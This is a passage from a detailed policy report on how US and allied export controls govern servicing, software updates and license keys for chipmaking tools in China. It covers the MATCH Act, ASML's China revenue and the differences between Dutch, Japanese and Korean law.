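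The vendors' losses are better documented than their customers'. On July 2, Synopsys (2025) was still assessing the effect on its business. That September it reported disappointing results and partly blamed the restrictions, which it said had disrupted new chip projects in China. Cadence was also still restoring access when Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported the reversal. There seems to be no public count of the customers' delayed chips or lost working days.

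The episode showed that vendors can cut off an entire country within days of receiving a letter, including customers who have already paid. It also gave every Chinese chip designer a good reason to download updates early, ask for keys that last longer and test Chinese software, so a second cutoff of the same length would probably do less damage.

### What the comparison suggests

Jinhua and YMTC both made memory chips with American tools, and both lost support from the engineers of the same three toolmakers. Jinhua's project collapsed within months, while YMTC's factory kept running at nearly full capacity, probably because YMTC already had a working process, trained staff and a stock of parts. This fits the engineering evidence that a tool can run for a long time on its existing software and recipes, and that outside help matters most when something has to change.

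But YMTC and Jinhua differed in other ways. YMTC had developed its own chip architecture, while Jinhua depended on UMC. YMTC also lost its support in 2022, four years after Jinhua, when Chinese toolmakers had more to offer. By then it had seen what happened to Jinhua and Huawei, which gave it and other Chinese chip companies reason to stockpile spare parts.

A company that constantly needs new American goods is more vulnerable to export controls than one that already owns its equipment. In 2018, a US trade ban crippled the telecommunications company ZTE for about three months, until it agreed to a settlement. ZTE needed new American components for the products it sold. A chip factory also needs spare parts, but its most important American purchases are already installed. Expiring software keys would make the factory more like ZTE, because it would have to keep getting new keys from its supplier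 and could not stockpile them indefinitely.

Any leverage from a cutoff is probably strongest after customers' stocks and keys have run out but before their replacements work. Few keys expire and few parts run out in 40 days, so the effect of a short cutoff depends mostly on how well customers can wait. Within four years, customers find replacements, as Huawei did for its older chips. For design software with three-year keys, Huawei's experience suggests that the period of strongest leverage would last only about a year for 14-nanometer chips and longer for more advanced ones, though this is a guess from a single company's account.

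The 2025 cutoff of design software is the closest test of control through access alone, since the customers kept their computers and staff, but it is a poor guide to what would happen with factory tools. Design software usually needs regular renewal, whereas the published contracts of Applied Materials and KLA make perpetual licenses the default, so a similar cutoff might leave most tools running. But a cutoff that did stop tools would do harm sooner, because a design team can work on something else for a few weeks, while a factory loses wafers from the first hour a critical tool is down. If the factory has only a few tools of that kind, the rest of the line soon has to wait.

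No known case shows what happens when a factory loses only a key or an update for its installed chipmaking tools but keeps its vendor's engineers and spare parts. The closest is the pause in tool upgrades at YMTC, but the engineers left at the same time, and restrictions on parts followed two months later.

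## Toolmakers' accounts and the dispute over how far to cut support

Toolmakers know best how much Chinese factories depend on their support, but they also lose money when a government cuts it off. Since April 2026, the dispute over how much support to cut has centered on the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing many of the machines already in China.

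### What China pays the toolmakers

The first rounds of controls did not reduce toolmakers' sales to China. On the day BIS issued the December 2024 rule, Schneider interviewed Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis for *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*. Patel estimated that China's share of the big toolmakers' sales had risen from about 30 percent to the high 40s after October 2022, peaking at 49 percent at some companies. Chinese buyers could still get most of what they needed, and they bought it before the next round of controls.

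Patel expected the December rule to follow the same pattern, with no loss for some suppliers. He pointed out that Applied Materials' largest Chinese customer, CXMT, was still not on the Entity List. His forecast was provisional because he had only just read the rule, but it fits the rule's design. According to CSIS, one of the three aims of the controls since 2022 has been to limit the damage to American companies' revenue and profits.

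Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 fiscal years. That total is a poor measure of what the rule cost them because it combines new machines with services, and because Lam's and KLA's fiscal years began five months before the rule.

ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. The House Select Committee on the CCP gave a much higher figure of 59 percent for 2024, but that figure is for lithography systems, while the 20 percent is a share of all revenue, including EUV machines that China cannot buy. Demand for AI chips elsewhere has also increased ASML's total sales. The company's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese demand was still strong and expected new factories to support it in 2027 and beyond.

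If China's share of ASML's service and upgrade revenue, €2.8 billion worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, equals its share of total sales, it pays ASML roughly:

0.20 × €2.8 billion × 4 ≈ €2.2 billion a year

The true figure could be higher, because China bought so many machines in 2023 and 2024, or lower, because it has no EUV machines to maintain. The estimate also combines spare parts, engineers' visits, software and performance upgrades, so it does not show what Chinese factories pay for software alone.

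ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* puts revenue from servicing tools in China at up to 25 percent of an allied toolmaker's income. This cannot be right for ASML in 2026, since all its sales in China come to about 20 percent. The figure would make more sense as the share of a company's total revenue that comes from servicing tools worldwide.

The Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad estimated that the MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is close to ASML's entire Chinese business. At the second-quarter 2026 rate of €9.3 billion a quarter, ASML's annual sales would be about €37 billion. China's 20 percent share would be €7.4 billion, or nearly $9 billion at $1.20 to the euro. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the bill exempts existing foreign-owned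 factories and does not restrict some sales of older machines.

These figures show what customers pay for support, not how much output they would lose without it. Spread over the roughly 1,600 ASML machines in China, €2.2 billion is about €1.4 million per machine. An immersion scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, with 30 exposures per finished wafer, contributes to about 64,000 finished wafers a year. Even at an assumed $1,000 each, those wafers would be worth $64 million. The factory could lose far more than it pays for support if the scanner stopped, but it might lose almost nothing if its own engineers could do the support work.

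### What the MATCH Act would cut off

The MATCH Act would place limits on allied companies similar to those that already apply when American toolmakers service advanced-node factories in China. The first House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, US agencies would have to claim jurisdiction over the allies' tools, for example on the grounds that the tools contain American parts or chips made with American technology.

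In June, the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, offered a softer version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

| | April bill | June amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servicing of the listed advanced tools anywhere in China | Export license needed; policy of denial | Export license needed; no clear policy of denial |
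| Factories where the servicing of other tools is covered too | Advanced-node factories; any factory linked to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker | Advanced-node factories; those of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that US customer or end-use rules already restrict; Chinese toolmakers |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Software updates named as servicing | Yes | Yes |

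Both versions exempt existing factories in China owned by companies based outside the countries of concern. They cover essentially all immersion lithography machines, including the less precise ones that BIS moved to 3B993 in 2024.

The June amendment is ambiguous about how officials should treat applications to service tools. It requires agencies to certify that they review these applications "under the same standard". That could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports, or only that the United States and its allies must treat applications alike.

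Both texts define "servicing" to cover in-person and remote work, including "updating software or firmware", diagnosis, calibration, training and process adjustments. This definition is much broader than the 1 percent throughput test in the December 2024 rule. Under the bill, even a bug fix for an immersion scanner would need an export license. So would an update to the operating software of the less precise scanners, although that software currently seems to be on no control list.

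The April text goes further and counts chipmaking software as "equipment" if it already needs an export license for every destination in a country of concern when the bill passes. For China, software under entries 3D992 and 3D002 would qualify, but most software under 3D993 would not, because its license requirement depends on the customer. The June amendment drops this provision, though software can still count as one of the "applicable items" that suppliers may not send to the covered factories.

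Neither text mentions software keys. For a covered factory, a renewal key would probably need the same permission as the software it unlocks, because section 734.19(b) of the export regulations treats the two alike. Feature-unlock keys are harder to classify. The December 2024 rule leaves them out of section 734.19(b), but a vendor that switches on a dormant function in a factory's scanner may be carrying out "customization", which the bill lists as servicing. BIS would have to settle this if the bill became law.

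### The case for cutting support

Supporters of tighter limits point out that governments cannot recall machines Chinese factories have already bought, but can still block the work that keeps them productive. ChinaTalk explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at factories to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. Without these staff, it argues, China's most advanced factories might "grind to a halt", and some unnamed experts believe that all the affected tools would stop working within a year.

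YMTC kept its factory busy after losing its American engineers, which makes such a rapid halt less likely, at least for American etch, deposition and inspection tools. But YMTC could still get support from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and the MATCH Act would take that away. China also has the fewest alternatives in lithography. According to ChinaTalk, advanced chipmaking in China might not recover for some years if ASML's machines became inoperable.

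American toolmakers also have a commercial grievance, because they had to withdraw from advanced Chinese factories while their foreign competitors stayed. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, describes the bill as closing this "allied gap". According to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), the bill is meant to keep adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that they cannot build themselves, and to close loopholes in servicing. The gap may also cost American companies sales of new machines, since a factory choosing between two etch tools has good reason to prefer the one whose maker can still repair it.

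Supporters also want to stop Chinese groups from moving equipment between factories. TrendForce notes that a group could previously buy tools through an unlisted factory that made older chips, then use them elsewhere in the group. The April bill would make this harder by covering a group's factories and affiliates together.

A law would also be harder to trade away than the design-software restrictions of 2025, which BIS withdrew as part of a deal with China. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would limit what US negotiators could concede, and that they could tell China the decision belonged to Congress. Its description of the resulting controls as "almost immutable" is too strong, because both House texts expire after five years and the executive branch would still decide how strictly to enforce the controls.

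### The case against

American toolmakers have long warned that losing Chinese customers would do lasting damage to their industry. Revenue from China helps pay for research on next-generation tools, and the lost sales could go to foreign competitors or finance Chinese ones. Schneider thought BIS had taken these fears seriously in the December 2024 rule, and faulted the rule for conceding too much to industry.

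The sales figures do not support the strongest version of the warning, since China's purchases rose after the first controls. Greg Allen of CSIS, the second analyst in Schneider's discussion, added that ASML's executives base their forecasts on worldwide demand for chips. If a phone's chips are not made in China, a factory in Taiwan or South Korea will need machines to make them. This argument works for new machines but less well for servicing, because a service contract for a scanner in Shanghai cannot move to Taiwan. However, the factories that take over Shanghai's orders may buy more support.

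ASML's own objections are mainly strategic. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) reports that Fouquet argued at an event in November 2026 that refusing a technology entirely drives customers to develop their own. He also said that ASML knows the condition of its machines because it maintains them, and warned that if it left, it would lose control of them and other companies would immediately offer to service them under another brand. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, whose customers' factories were still running normally.

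Fouquet has an interest in keeping the service business, but YMTC's record is consistent with this last claim. His point about control is weaker, because ASML's access did not prevent the third-party scanner upgrades that the Financial Times reported in 2025. ASML may have learned more about those machines than it would have without that access, but it has not published any evidence of this.

According to ChinaTalk, a ban might accomplish less than its supporters hope. Most of the engineers who service ASML and Tokyo Electron tools in China are Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors. The factories could hire them to do the same work at higher pay. Routine maintenance would therefore continue, though specialists sometimes come from the Netherlands for difficult jobs.

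Parts would be a bigger problem than labor. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser source, usually from Cymer or Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to tell whether those companies could still deliver. Both texts seem clearer than that, since they cover components and the June amendment names DUV light sources among the parts officials must assess. Beijing RSLaser might supply a Chinese replacement, and unauthorized makers already copy many parts from leaked designs. But China still lags in light sources, so a substitute might keep a scanner running, but at lower output.

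Software is another obstacle for the local engineers, who would take their experience with them but not their employer's diagnostic programs or future updates. TrendForce expects third parties to struggle to fully replace the vendors' proprietary software and process parameters. A ban that removed only engineers would therefore be much easier to overcome than one that also cut off parts and software.

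The last objection concerns the allies. ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act with President Reagan's 1982 attempt to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk finds the bill less risky because negotiations have gone on for years and because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy supply, whereas tool sales mainly affect a few companies.

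### Could a service ban help China?

In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a lithography engineer writing under a pseudonym, opposes the bill. The engineer estimates that about 350 advanced ASML scanners, worth more than $25 billion, are operating in China, and argues that if ASML had to abandon them, the Chinese lithography company Shanghai Aishengna could service them all and copy them part by part.

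In this account, the machines' operating data would be even more valuable than their parts. ASML uses this data, which the factories cannot see, to improve its designs. A Chinese toolmaker with access to this data could learn how ASML develops a scanner and eventually build one itself, and US export controls would then no longer matter.

The author also rejects the idea that Washington must act quickly. Nikon builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's, the author argues, yet it cannot get them into advanced factories. If China can keep buying some foreign scanners, a domestic newcomer will face the same problem. Meanwhile, the chips China can make with its current machines will become obsolete.

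The engineer claims 30 years of experience in lithography, and part of the argument is plausible. A factory that lets a competitor take apart an ASML scanner today risks losing ASML's help with its other ASML machines. A service ban would remove that deterrent. It would also push experienced field engineers toward Chinese employers and give those employers customers.

But Chinese factories already own the machines and can take one apart to study it if they think the knowledge is worth losing a machine. Doing so also wouldn't reveal how to make a scanner's lenses or produce hundreds of machines with the same precision. The hidden data would be hard to get too, because whatever keeps the factories from reading it now would still be in place after ASML's engineers left. A Chinese company would have to break that protection or install its own sensors and software.

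The comparison with Nikon is even weaker, because Nikon has to win over customers who can freely choose ASML. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's best machines, and the government wants them to use domestic ones, so Aishengna may find buyers even for a clearly inferior scanner. Whether a ban would speed up Aishengna more than it would hurt the factories depends on how quickly ASML's scanners lose accuracy without the company's support, and there are no public measurements of that.

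### Stockpiles and Chinese replacements

Chinese companies have prepared for further restrictions. In December 2024, Allen estimated they had bought three to five years' worth of equipment in advance. ASML had told investors that its Chinese customers were struggling to install machines as fast as they received them. Allen thought the purchases in the 49 percent quarter were meant for 2025 to 2027, and he expected Chinese demand to fall within a year or two whatever the US government did. Patel was less sure, because strategic priorities, rather than the market, often drive Chinese purchases.

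Stockpiling machines protects a factory against a ban on sales but not necessarily against a ban on servicing. Experts must still install and calibrate a stored scanner, and the MATCH Act counts both tasks as servicing. If Congress passed the bill at the end of December 2026, the deadline for allies would fall in late May 2027 under the April version and late August under the June version, before any extension. Factories would then have several months to install the machines they have and order more parts. Both versions address this risk by allowing officials to extend the deadline only after they report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

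Uninstalled machines can also supply spare parts, as dismantled scanners already have for some third-party upgrades. This supply can easily cover parts that fail at random, but parts that every machine uses up on a regular schedule, such as laser components, would run out sooner.

How well Chinese tools could replace foreign ones depends on the type of tool. Overall figures, such as Chinese toolmakers' 14 percent share of their home market in 2023 or YMTC's 70 percent target for its next factory, don't show these differences. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etch and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may process fewer wafers and China could not quickly build enough of them to replace Tokyo Electron's. China has no comparable alternative to foreign lithography tools.

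This makes ASML's warning about Chinese competitors hard to test. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, Zhang reports. But China was already paying for that development, and YMTC made its plans for domestic tools while ASML could still service its scanners. A ban would add to an effort that earlier controls had encouraged, probably more by bringing Chinese companies new customers and engineers than by bringing them government money.

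Cutting support for etch and deposition tools mostly strengthens Chinese suppliers that are nearly ready to take over. The case for a ban is stronger in lithography, where a Chinese replacement is furthest away, but there the United States also depends most on the cooperation of a foreign company and its government.

### The state of the bill

Baumgartner introduced the House bill on April 2, 2026, and Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim led a companion bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*. ChinaTalk found that the first House and Senate versions were the same in substance, though the Senate version put more emphasis on incentives for allies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the House bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, which lists 19 Republican and nine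 Democratic cosponsors.

The bill's supporters then turned to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. By late November, the MATCH Act was part of the Senate's version, according to @lithos_graphein, who notes that the Senate text is the one that would cut off servicing. That is consistent with the softer wording of Baumgartner's June amendment.

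The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. A few days later he called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also expressed serious concerns.

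On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip export bills to the final defense package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) did not name the bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, counted three and described the main one as a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class AI chips to China. Scott's endorsement therefore does not settle whether the package will include the MATCH Act, or whether it would require officials to refuse applications to service tools.

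## Software, keys and updates from Dutch, Japanese and Korean toolmakers

A Chinese factory that loses updates from Applied Materials cannot get them from Tokyo Electron instead, because a toolmaker's software normally works only on its own machines. But much of the equipment already installed in Chinese factories is Dutch or Japanese. A factory may still be able to get software, keys and updates for those tools lawfully, depending on whether the supplier needs permission from the US government, its own government, both or neither. The software does not always fall under the same rules as the machine it runs on.

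### When US rules cover foreign software

The two foreign direct product rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added in December 2024 apply only to "commodities", which the export regulations define as goods other than software and technology. One rule covers the most advanced tools going to Macau or any arms-embargoed destination. The other covers a wider range of equipment going to Footnote 5 companies. A foreign tool can come under either rule if it contains a chip made with American equipment, and BIS tells exporters to treat any chip in the tool as a warning sign. Software that a Dutch company sends by download contains no chip and is not a commodity, so neither rule covers it.

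An upgrade that combines software with new parts is different, because the parts are commodities. Suppose ASML sells a Footnote 5 company a kit that raises a scanner's output by more than 1 percent. The parts fall under 3B993 and may contain chips. Under the new rule, ASML needs no US export license if it ships them from the Netherlands, but it needs one if it ships them from Singapore or takes them from stock in China that it originally imported for another customer.

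Foreign software can still come under US rules in other ways. American programs remain under US jurisdiction wherever they go, so a Dutch company that re-exports one to China has to follow US rules. Those rules also cover anything sent from the United States, so a Japanese toolmaker that issues its software keys from an American data center is exporting them and might need a US export license if the customer is on the Entity List. If it issues the same keys from Japan for a program outside US jurisdiction, section 734.19(b) does not require a license.

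The 25 percent test for American content also applies to foreign software, but counts only code that would need an export license for the destination. BIS abolished this minimum for many tools that contain an American chip, but not for software. (One of the new clauses uses the broader word "item", but it lists only equipment.) A Dutch upgrade program worth €400,000 with €80,000 of controlled American code would be at 20 percent and stay outside US jurisdiction. With €120,000 of such code, it would be at 30 percent and the US rules would apply. The test is harder to use for a free bug fix, which has no price.

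Some older product rules cover software because they apply to any foreign-produced "item". They mainly concern supercomputers and companies listed with Footnote 1 or Footnote 4 on the Entity List. Footnote 1 covers Huawei and many of its affiliates. If a foreign toolmaker writes a program directly with certain American software or technology, it may need a US export license to send the program to one of these companies. The December 2024 rule added 3D992, 3D993 and 3D994 to the list of such American software. The list also includes 4D993, which covers some programs that generate source code automatically, so a foreign toolmaker has to check its programming tools as well as its chipmaking software. An even older rule can cover foreign software subject to national security controls if its maker used certain sensitive American technology.

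Section 744.6 also restricts what US persons can do, even when the software itself is outside US jurisdiction. An American company needs an export license to help send China any foreign program that meets the description in 3D992, whoever the customer is. It also needs one to support advanced-node production with other foreign software. But since late 2023, BIS has exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or a partner country. An American engineer employed by ASML in the Netherlands can therefore usually work on an update for China, but an American subsidiary of ASML may need a license for the same work.

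### The exemption for 33 countries and South Korea's position

The 33 exempt countries include the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. A company in one of them can send China the most advanced tools without a US export license if the tools are under US jurisdiction only because of the new product rule or its companion rule on American chips. The exemption does not apply to companies with a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed destination.

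None of this affects software, because the exemption is limited to items covered by those two rules, and both apply only to commodities. Software written abroad without significant American content does not need the exemption. American software cannot use it, so a company in Amsterdam sending American 3D992 software to Shanghai still needs a US export license.

South Korea is missing from the list, even though it meets the criteria BIS gave for exempting countries, which are membership in multilateral export control groups and the legal authority to control important chipmaking tools. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2025 study by Allen and Goldston, suggests a more practical reason for the omission. The United States was willing to restrict companies from countries that had not aligned their controls with its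 own, and South Korea could gain an exemption by adopting equivalent ones. BIS considers controls equivalent only if the country lists the item and reviews applications under the same policy as the United States.

A Korean toolmaker may need a US export license for a circuit board because the board contains a chip. It probably does not need one for a software update to the same machine if it wrote the update in South Korea without much American code.

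### What Dutch law controls

The Dutch government has controlled software since it listed its first advanced chipmaking tools in June 2023. The listing in the Staatscourant (2023), the official gazette, included software specially designed for the tools' development, production or use, and therefore the programs a factory runs every day.

The first list also covered other equipment, such as certain deposition tools, but its only immersion scanners were ASML's more precise models, the NXT:2000i and later. In October 2023, the United States claimed jurisdiction over ASML's shipments of the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i because they contained American parts. According to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024), members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to keep up with two licensing systems.

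Section 734.4(a)(3) limits the US claim over these scanners by restoring the ordinary 25 percent test if the exporting country puts the equipment on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in September 2024 through an order in the Staatscourant (2024). ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) confirmed that the company would apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licenses to ship both models.

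The US claim had concerned "equipment", so for nearly a year ASML could need a US export license to ship an NXT:1980i but no license from either government to supply a Dutch-written update for one already in China. This gap closed in September 2024. A few days after the order, Sterling reported for Reuters that the Dutch foreign ministry had confirmed ASML needed an export license to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it had already sold to Chinese customers, including the two older models.

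*The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) stresses that the measure is not an export ban. Officials assess each application individually, and the requirement applies to every destination outside the EU, not only China.

Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), an order in force since April 2025, brought the Dutch list closer to the American one. It added several deposition, cleaning and measuring tools, and computational lithography software for DUV masks. It also covers equipment that raises a listed scanner's output by at least 1 percent. The American list covers only increases of more than 1 percent, so a part that adds exactly 1 percent is on the Dutch list only. The order has no separate throughput item for software, but one would add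 little because entry 3D806 already covers software for using the less precise immersion scanners.

In November 2025, the controls on the more precise immersion scanners and their software moved from the Dutch list to the EU's common list, so every EU country must now require an export license for that software. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) kept the less precise scanners, their software and the DUV mask programs on the Dutch list. That list covers exports from the Netherlands, so it may not apply to a mask program that a company sends from Germany or Belgium.

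### Bug fixes, keys and spare parts under Dutch law

The Dutch list adopts the general notes of the EU's list, one of which exempts the minimum code needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item whose export the authorities have authorized. A simple bug fix for a scanner that ASML exported under a license may therefore not need its own license. The exemption does not appear to cover the many scanners that ASML sold in China before they needed a Dutch export license. That would fit the foreign ministry's statement about updates, which sounds absolute but concerned machines that came under restrictions after their sale.

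The Dutch orders do not mention software keys. The EU defines software as programs, and a short renewal code may not count as one. On a narrow reading, ASML would need an export license to update a Chinese customer's scanner but not to supply a key that keeps the existing program running. Officials could argue that a key is part of the software it activates. A key that unlocks a feature raises the same question, especially if the feature speeds up the scanner, because the 1 percent rule covers only equipment.

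A company that is unsure can submit a trial application to the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax and customs administration, before it sends anything. Trial applications use the same form as actual ones, and that form covers both listed tools and their software.

The list covers spare parts "specially designed" for the listed tools, but usually not generic parts. In December 2025, the Dutch news program Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had supplied a component to a Chinese military institute. According to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*, ASML said the parts were old and generic and did not need an export license. Nieuwsuur could not establish which DUV machine the institute had, so the case does not show how Dutch officials treat parts for listed scanners.

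### What Japan and South Korea control

In July 2023, Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including immersion lithography machines. Allen and Goldston trace the legal basis to the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Like the Dutch rules, Japan's apply to all regions and do not single out China. Reuters reported at the time that Japan would not deny applications by default.

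Japanese law also controls programs connected with listed goods, but it is less clear how far this covers ordinary operating software for the 23 types of equipment. The Japanese government seems to have made no public statement like the Dutch one on updates for machines already sold. If the controls cover only programs for designing or making those tools, Tokyo Electron could send a Chinese factory a bug fix without a Japanese export license. If they also cover operating software, the company would need a license for fixes to the listed tools, but not for fixes to its many other tools.

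Unlike the Netherlands and Japan, South Korea has a law, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, that lets the government stop companies from transferring valuable technology abroad. Allen and Goldston cite a report by the Semiconductor Industry Association that South Korea had used the law "on numerous occasions" to block transfers to mainland China, even when no weapons were involved. But the law protects Korean companies' competitive position, so it fits source code and process know-how better than a routine update that helps a customer run a Korean machine.

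### Gaps in controls on customers and services

Allied controls depend mostly on the item being exported, while many US controls depend on the customer. Allen and Goldston found that no allied government had publicly imposed customer controls like the US Entity List on Chinese chip and AI companies. EU countries have no such controls in their export law and would have to use sanctions. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict particular customers, but on narrower grounds than the United States. Japan's list, for example, contains only organizations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

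The allies also had no equivalent of the US end-use control on advanced-node factories. For example, an American supplier needs an export license to send almost any software to a Chinese factory that is on the Entity List and makes 7-nanometer chips. If the same factory has a Japanese etch tool that is not among Japan's 23 controlled types, the toolmaker can usually send an update for it without a Japanese or US license, provided that the update has little American content and no military use.

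The allies restrict services even less. The United States treats help with advanced-node chips in China as possible support for weapons of mass destruction, which lets BIS control an engineer's work. Allen and Goldston found that the allies do not make this connection and generally do not control such services.

For ASML's listed scanners, however, the gap is smaller than this suggests. An engineer can inspect a scanner without a Dutch export license but may need a controlled part, program or set of repair instructions to fix it. The Dutch list also covers technology required to use these machines, and under EU law, "technology" can include training and technical advice. The Netherlands can therefore restrict much of ASML's service work without a general control on services.

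Allied controls also lack a real equivalent of the US product rules, so companies can avoid some of these controls by moving work abroad. After Japan tightened controls on certain chemicals for South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. Moving a software team is probably easier than moving a chemical plant, but the team would need the existing code and technical documents, and sending those abroad may require an export license.

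### Two ASML programs

ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands but develops part of its computational lithography software in California, where it bought the software company Brion in 2007. It therefore deals with a different government for scanner updates than for mask-correction software.

The new US product rules do not cover an operating software update that ASML's engineers wrote in the Netherlands for an NXT:1980Di in Shanghai. If the update's share of controlled American code is below 25 percent and no American subsidiary helps supply it, ASML normally needs no US export license, even for a factory on the Entity List. A Huawei affiliate could be an exception under the older product rules. The Dutch government does require an export license, unless the update qualifies as a minimal repair for a machine exported under license. For an NXT:2050i, the legal basis is the EU list, but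 Dutch officials still decide on the license.

The scanner's light source can complicate this because Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes it, is American. If ASML sends a Cymer program separately, it remains American software and US rules apply. If ASML builds Cymer's code into a larger Dutch program, that code counts toward the 25 percent threshold.

A mask-correction program from California is under US jurisdiction from the start and falls under 3D993. If a Chinese customer downloads it directly from California, only the US rules apply. If ASML sends it from the Netherlands, the program also needs a Dutch export license, because the Dutch list covers DUV mask software for every customer outside the EU.

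| What ASML sends | Unlisted factory making only older chips | Footnote 5 company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch-written update for an NXT:1980Di or NXT:2050i, from the Netherlands | Dutch export license | Dutch export license |
| Californian DUV mask program, from California | None | US export license |
| Californian DUV mask program, from the Netherlands | Dutch export license | US and Dutch export licenses |

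The table leaves out minimal repairs, Huawei affiliates and Dutch updates with a large share of American code. ASML may develop one mask program in several countries. The American share of the program's code would then determine whether a version assembled in the Netherlands comes under US rules, but ASML does not publish that share.

For the older-chip factory, the Dutch rules are stricter than the American ones, because a Dutch license requirement does not depend on the customer. Dutch officials may still routinely approve updates for such factories. For the Footnote 5 company, the US government can block the mask program on its own but generally has to persuade the Dutch government to block the scanner update. The MATCH Act is an attempt to change that.

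### Known decisions on updates and service

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan seems to publish how many applications for software updates it approves or refuses. The clearest Dutch decision concerned new machines. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had partly revoked a license for shipping NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners in 2023, affecting a few customers in China. The revocation shows that the Dutch government is willing to withdraw permission it has already given, but not that it has done so for software.

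In August 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Netherlands planned to restrict ASML's maintenance of its best DUV scanners in China. According to van Gerven's (2024) summary of the report, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in to US pressure*, the government would not renew ASML's licenses to service these machines and supply spare parts. The government does not appear to have confirmed whether it did so. In November 2026, ASML's chief executive described the company as still maintaining its machines in China, so the Netherlands had not stopped all service by then, but it may have refused support for particular models or customers.

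Fudzilla reported that ASML is allowed to maintain older scanners but not to improve their overlay, which suggests further limits. The Dutch list does not ban improving overlay, although an update that brings a scanner's overlay to 1.5 nanometers or better would move the scanner to the EU list. Any wider ban probably comes from conditions in ASML's export licenses, which are confidential. There is even less evidence for Japan, where there is no known case of the government approving or refusing an update for a tool in China.

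The Dutch government has been much more open about its opposition to the MATCH Act. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, partly on grounds of sovereignty. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (2026) quotes trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma telling parliament later that month that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He objected to Washington making the decision, which leaves the Dutch government free to refuse individual updates under its own rules.

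## Enforcement cases and the limits of control over keys and updates

The US government cannot by itself stop a Dutch company from sending a software update, but it can punish an American toolmaker for sending one to a restricted factory. The toolmaker issues the key, knows which machine it is for and keeps a record that American investigators can subpoena, so customs officers do not need to intercept the update. Because five companies make most of the world's chipmaking equipment, the government also has few suppliers to watch.

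### What a toolmaker knows about its customers

Toolmakers normally know who uses their machines because they customize each one for a particular factory and install it there, whereas a company that sells simple components through distributors may never learn who uses them. BIS's December 2024 guidance reflects this difference. Under Red Flag 21, a supplier should be suspicious if a distributor with no factory of its own orders a machine that is normally customized for the user.

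According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, SMIC bought 180 Applied Materials tools between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion. Most of them needed no export license at the time, and many are still running. Since BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, any update or renewal key for those tools has needed an export license if it is under US jurisdiction. BIS could therefore find most of the affected machines in Applied Materials' sales records.

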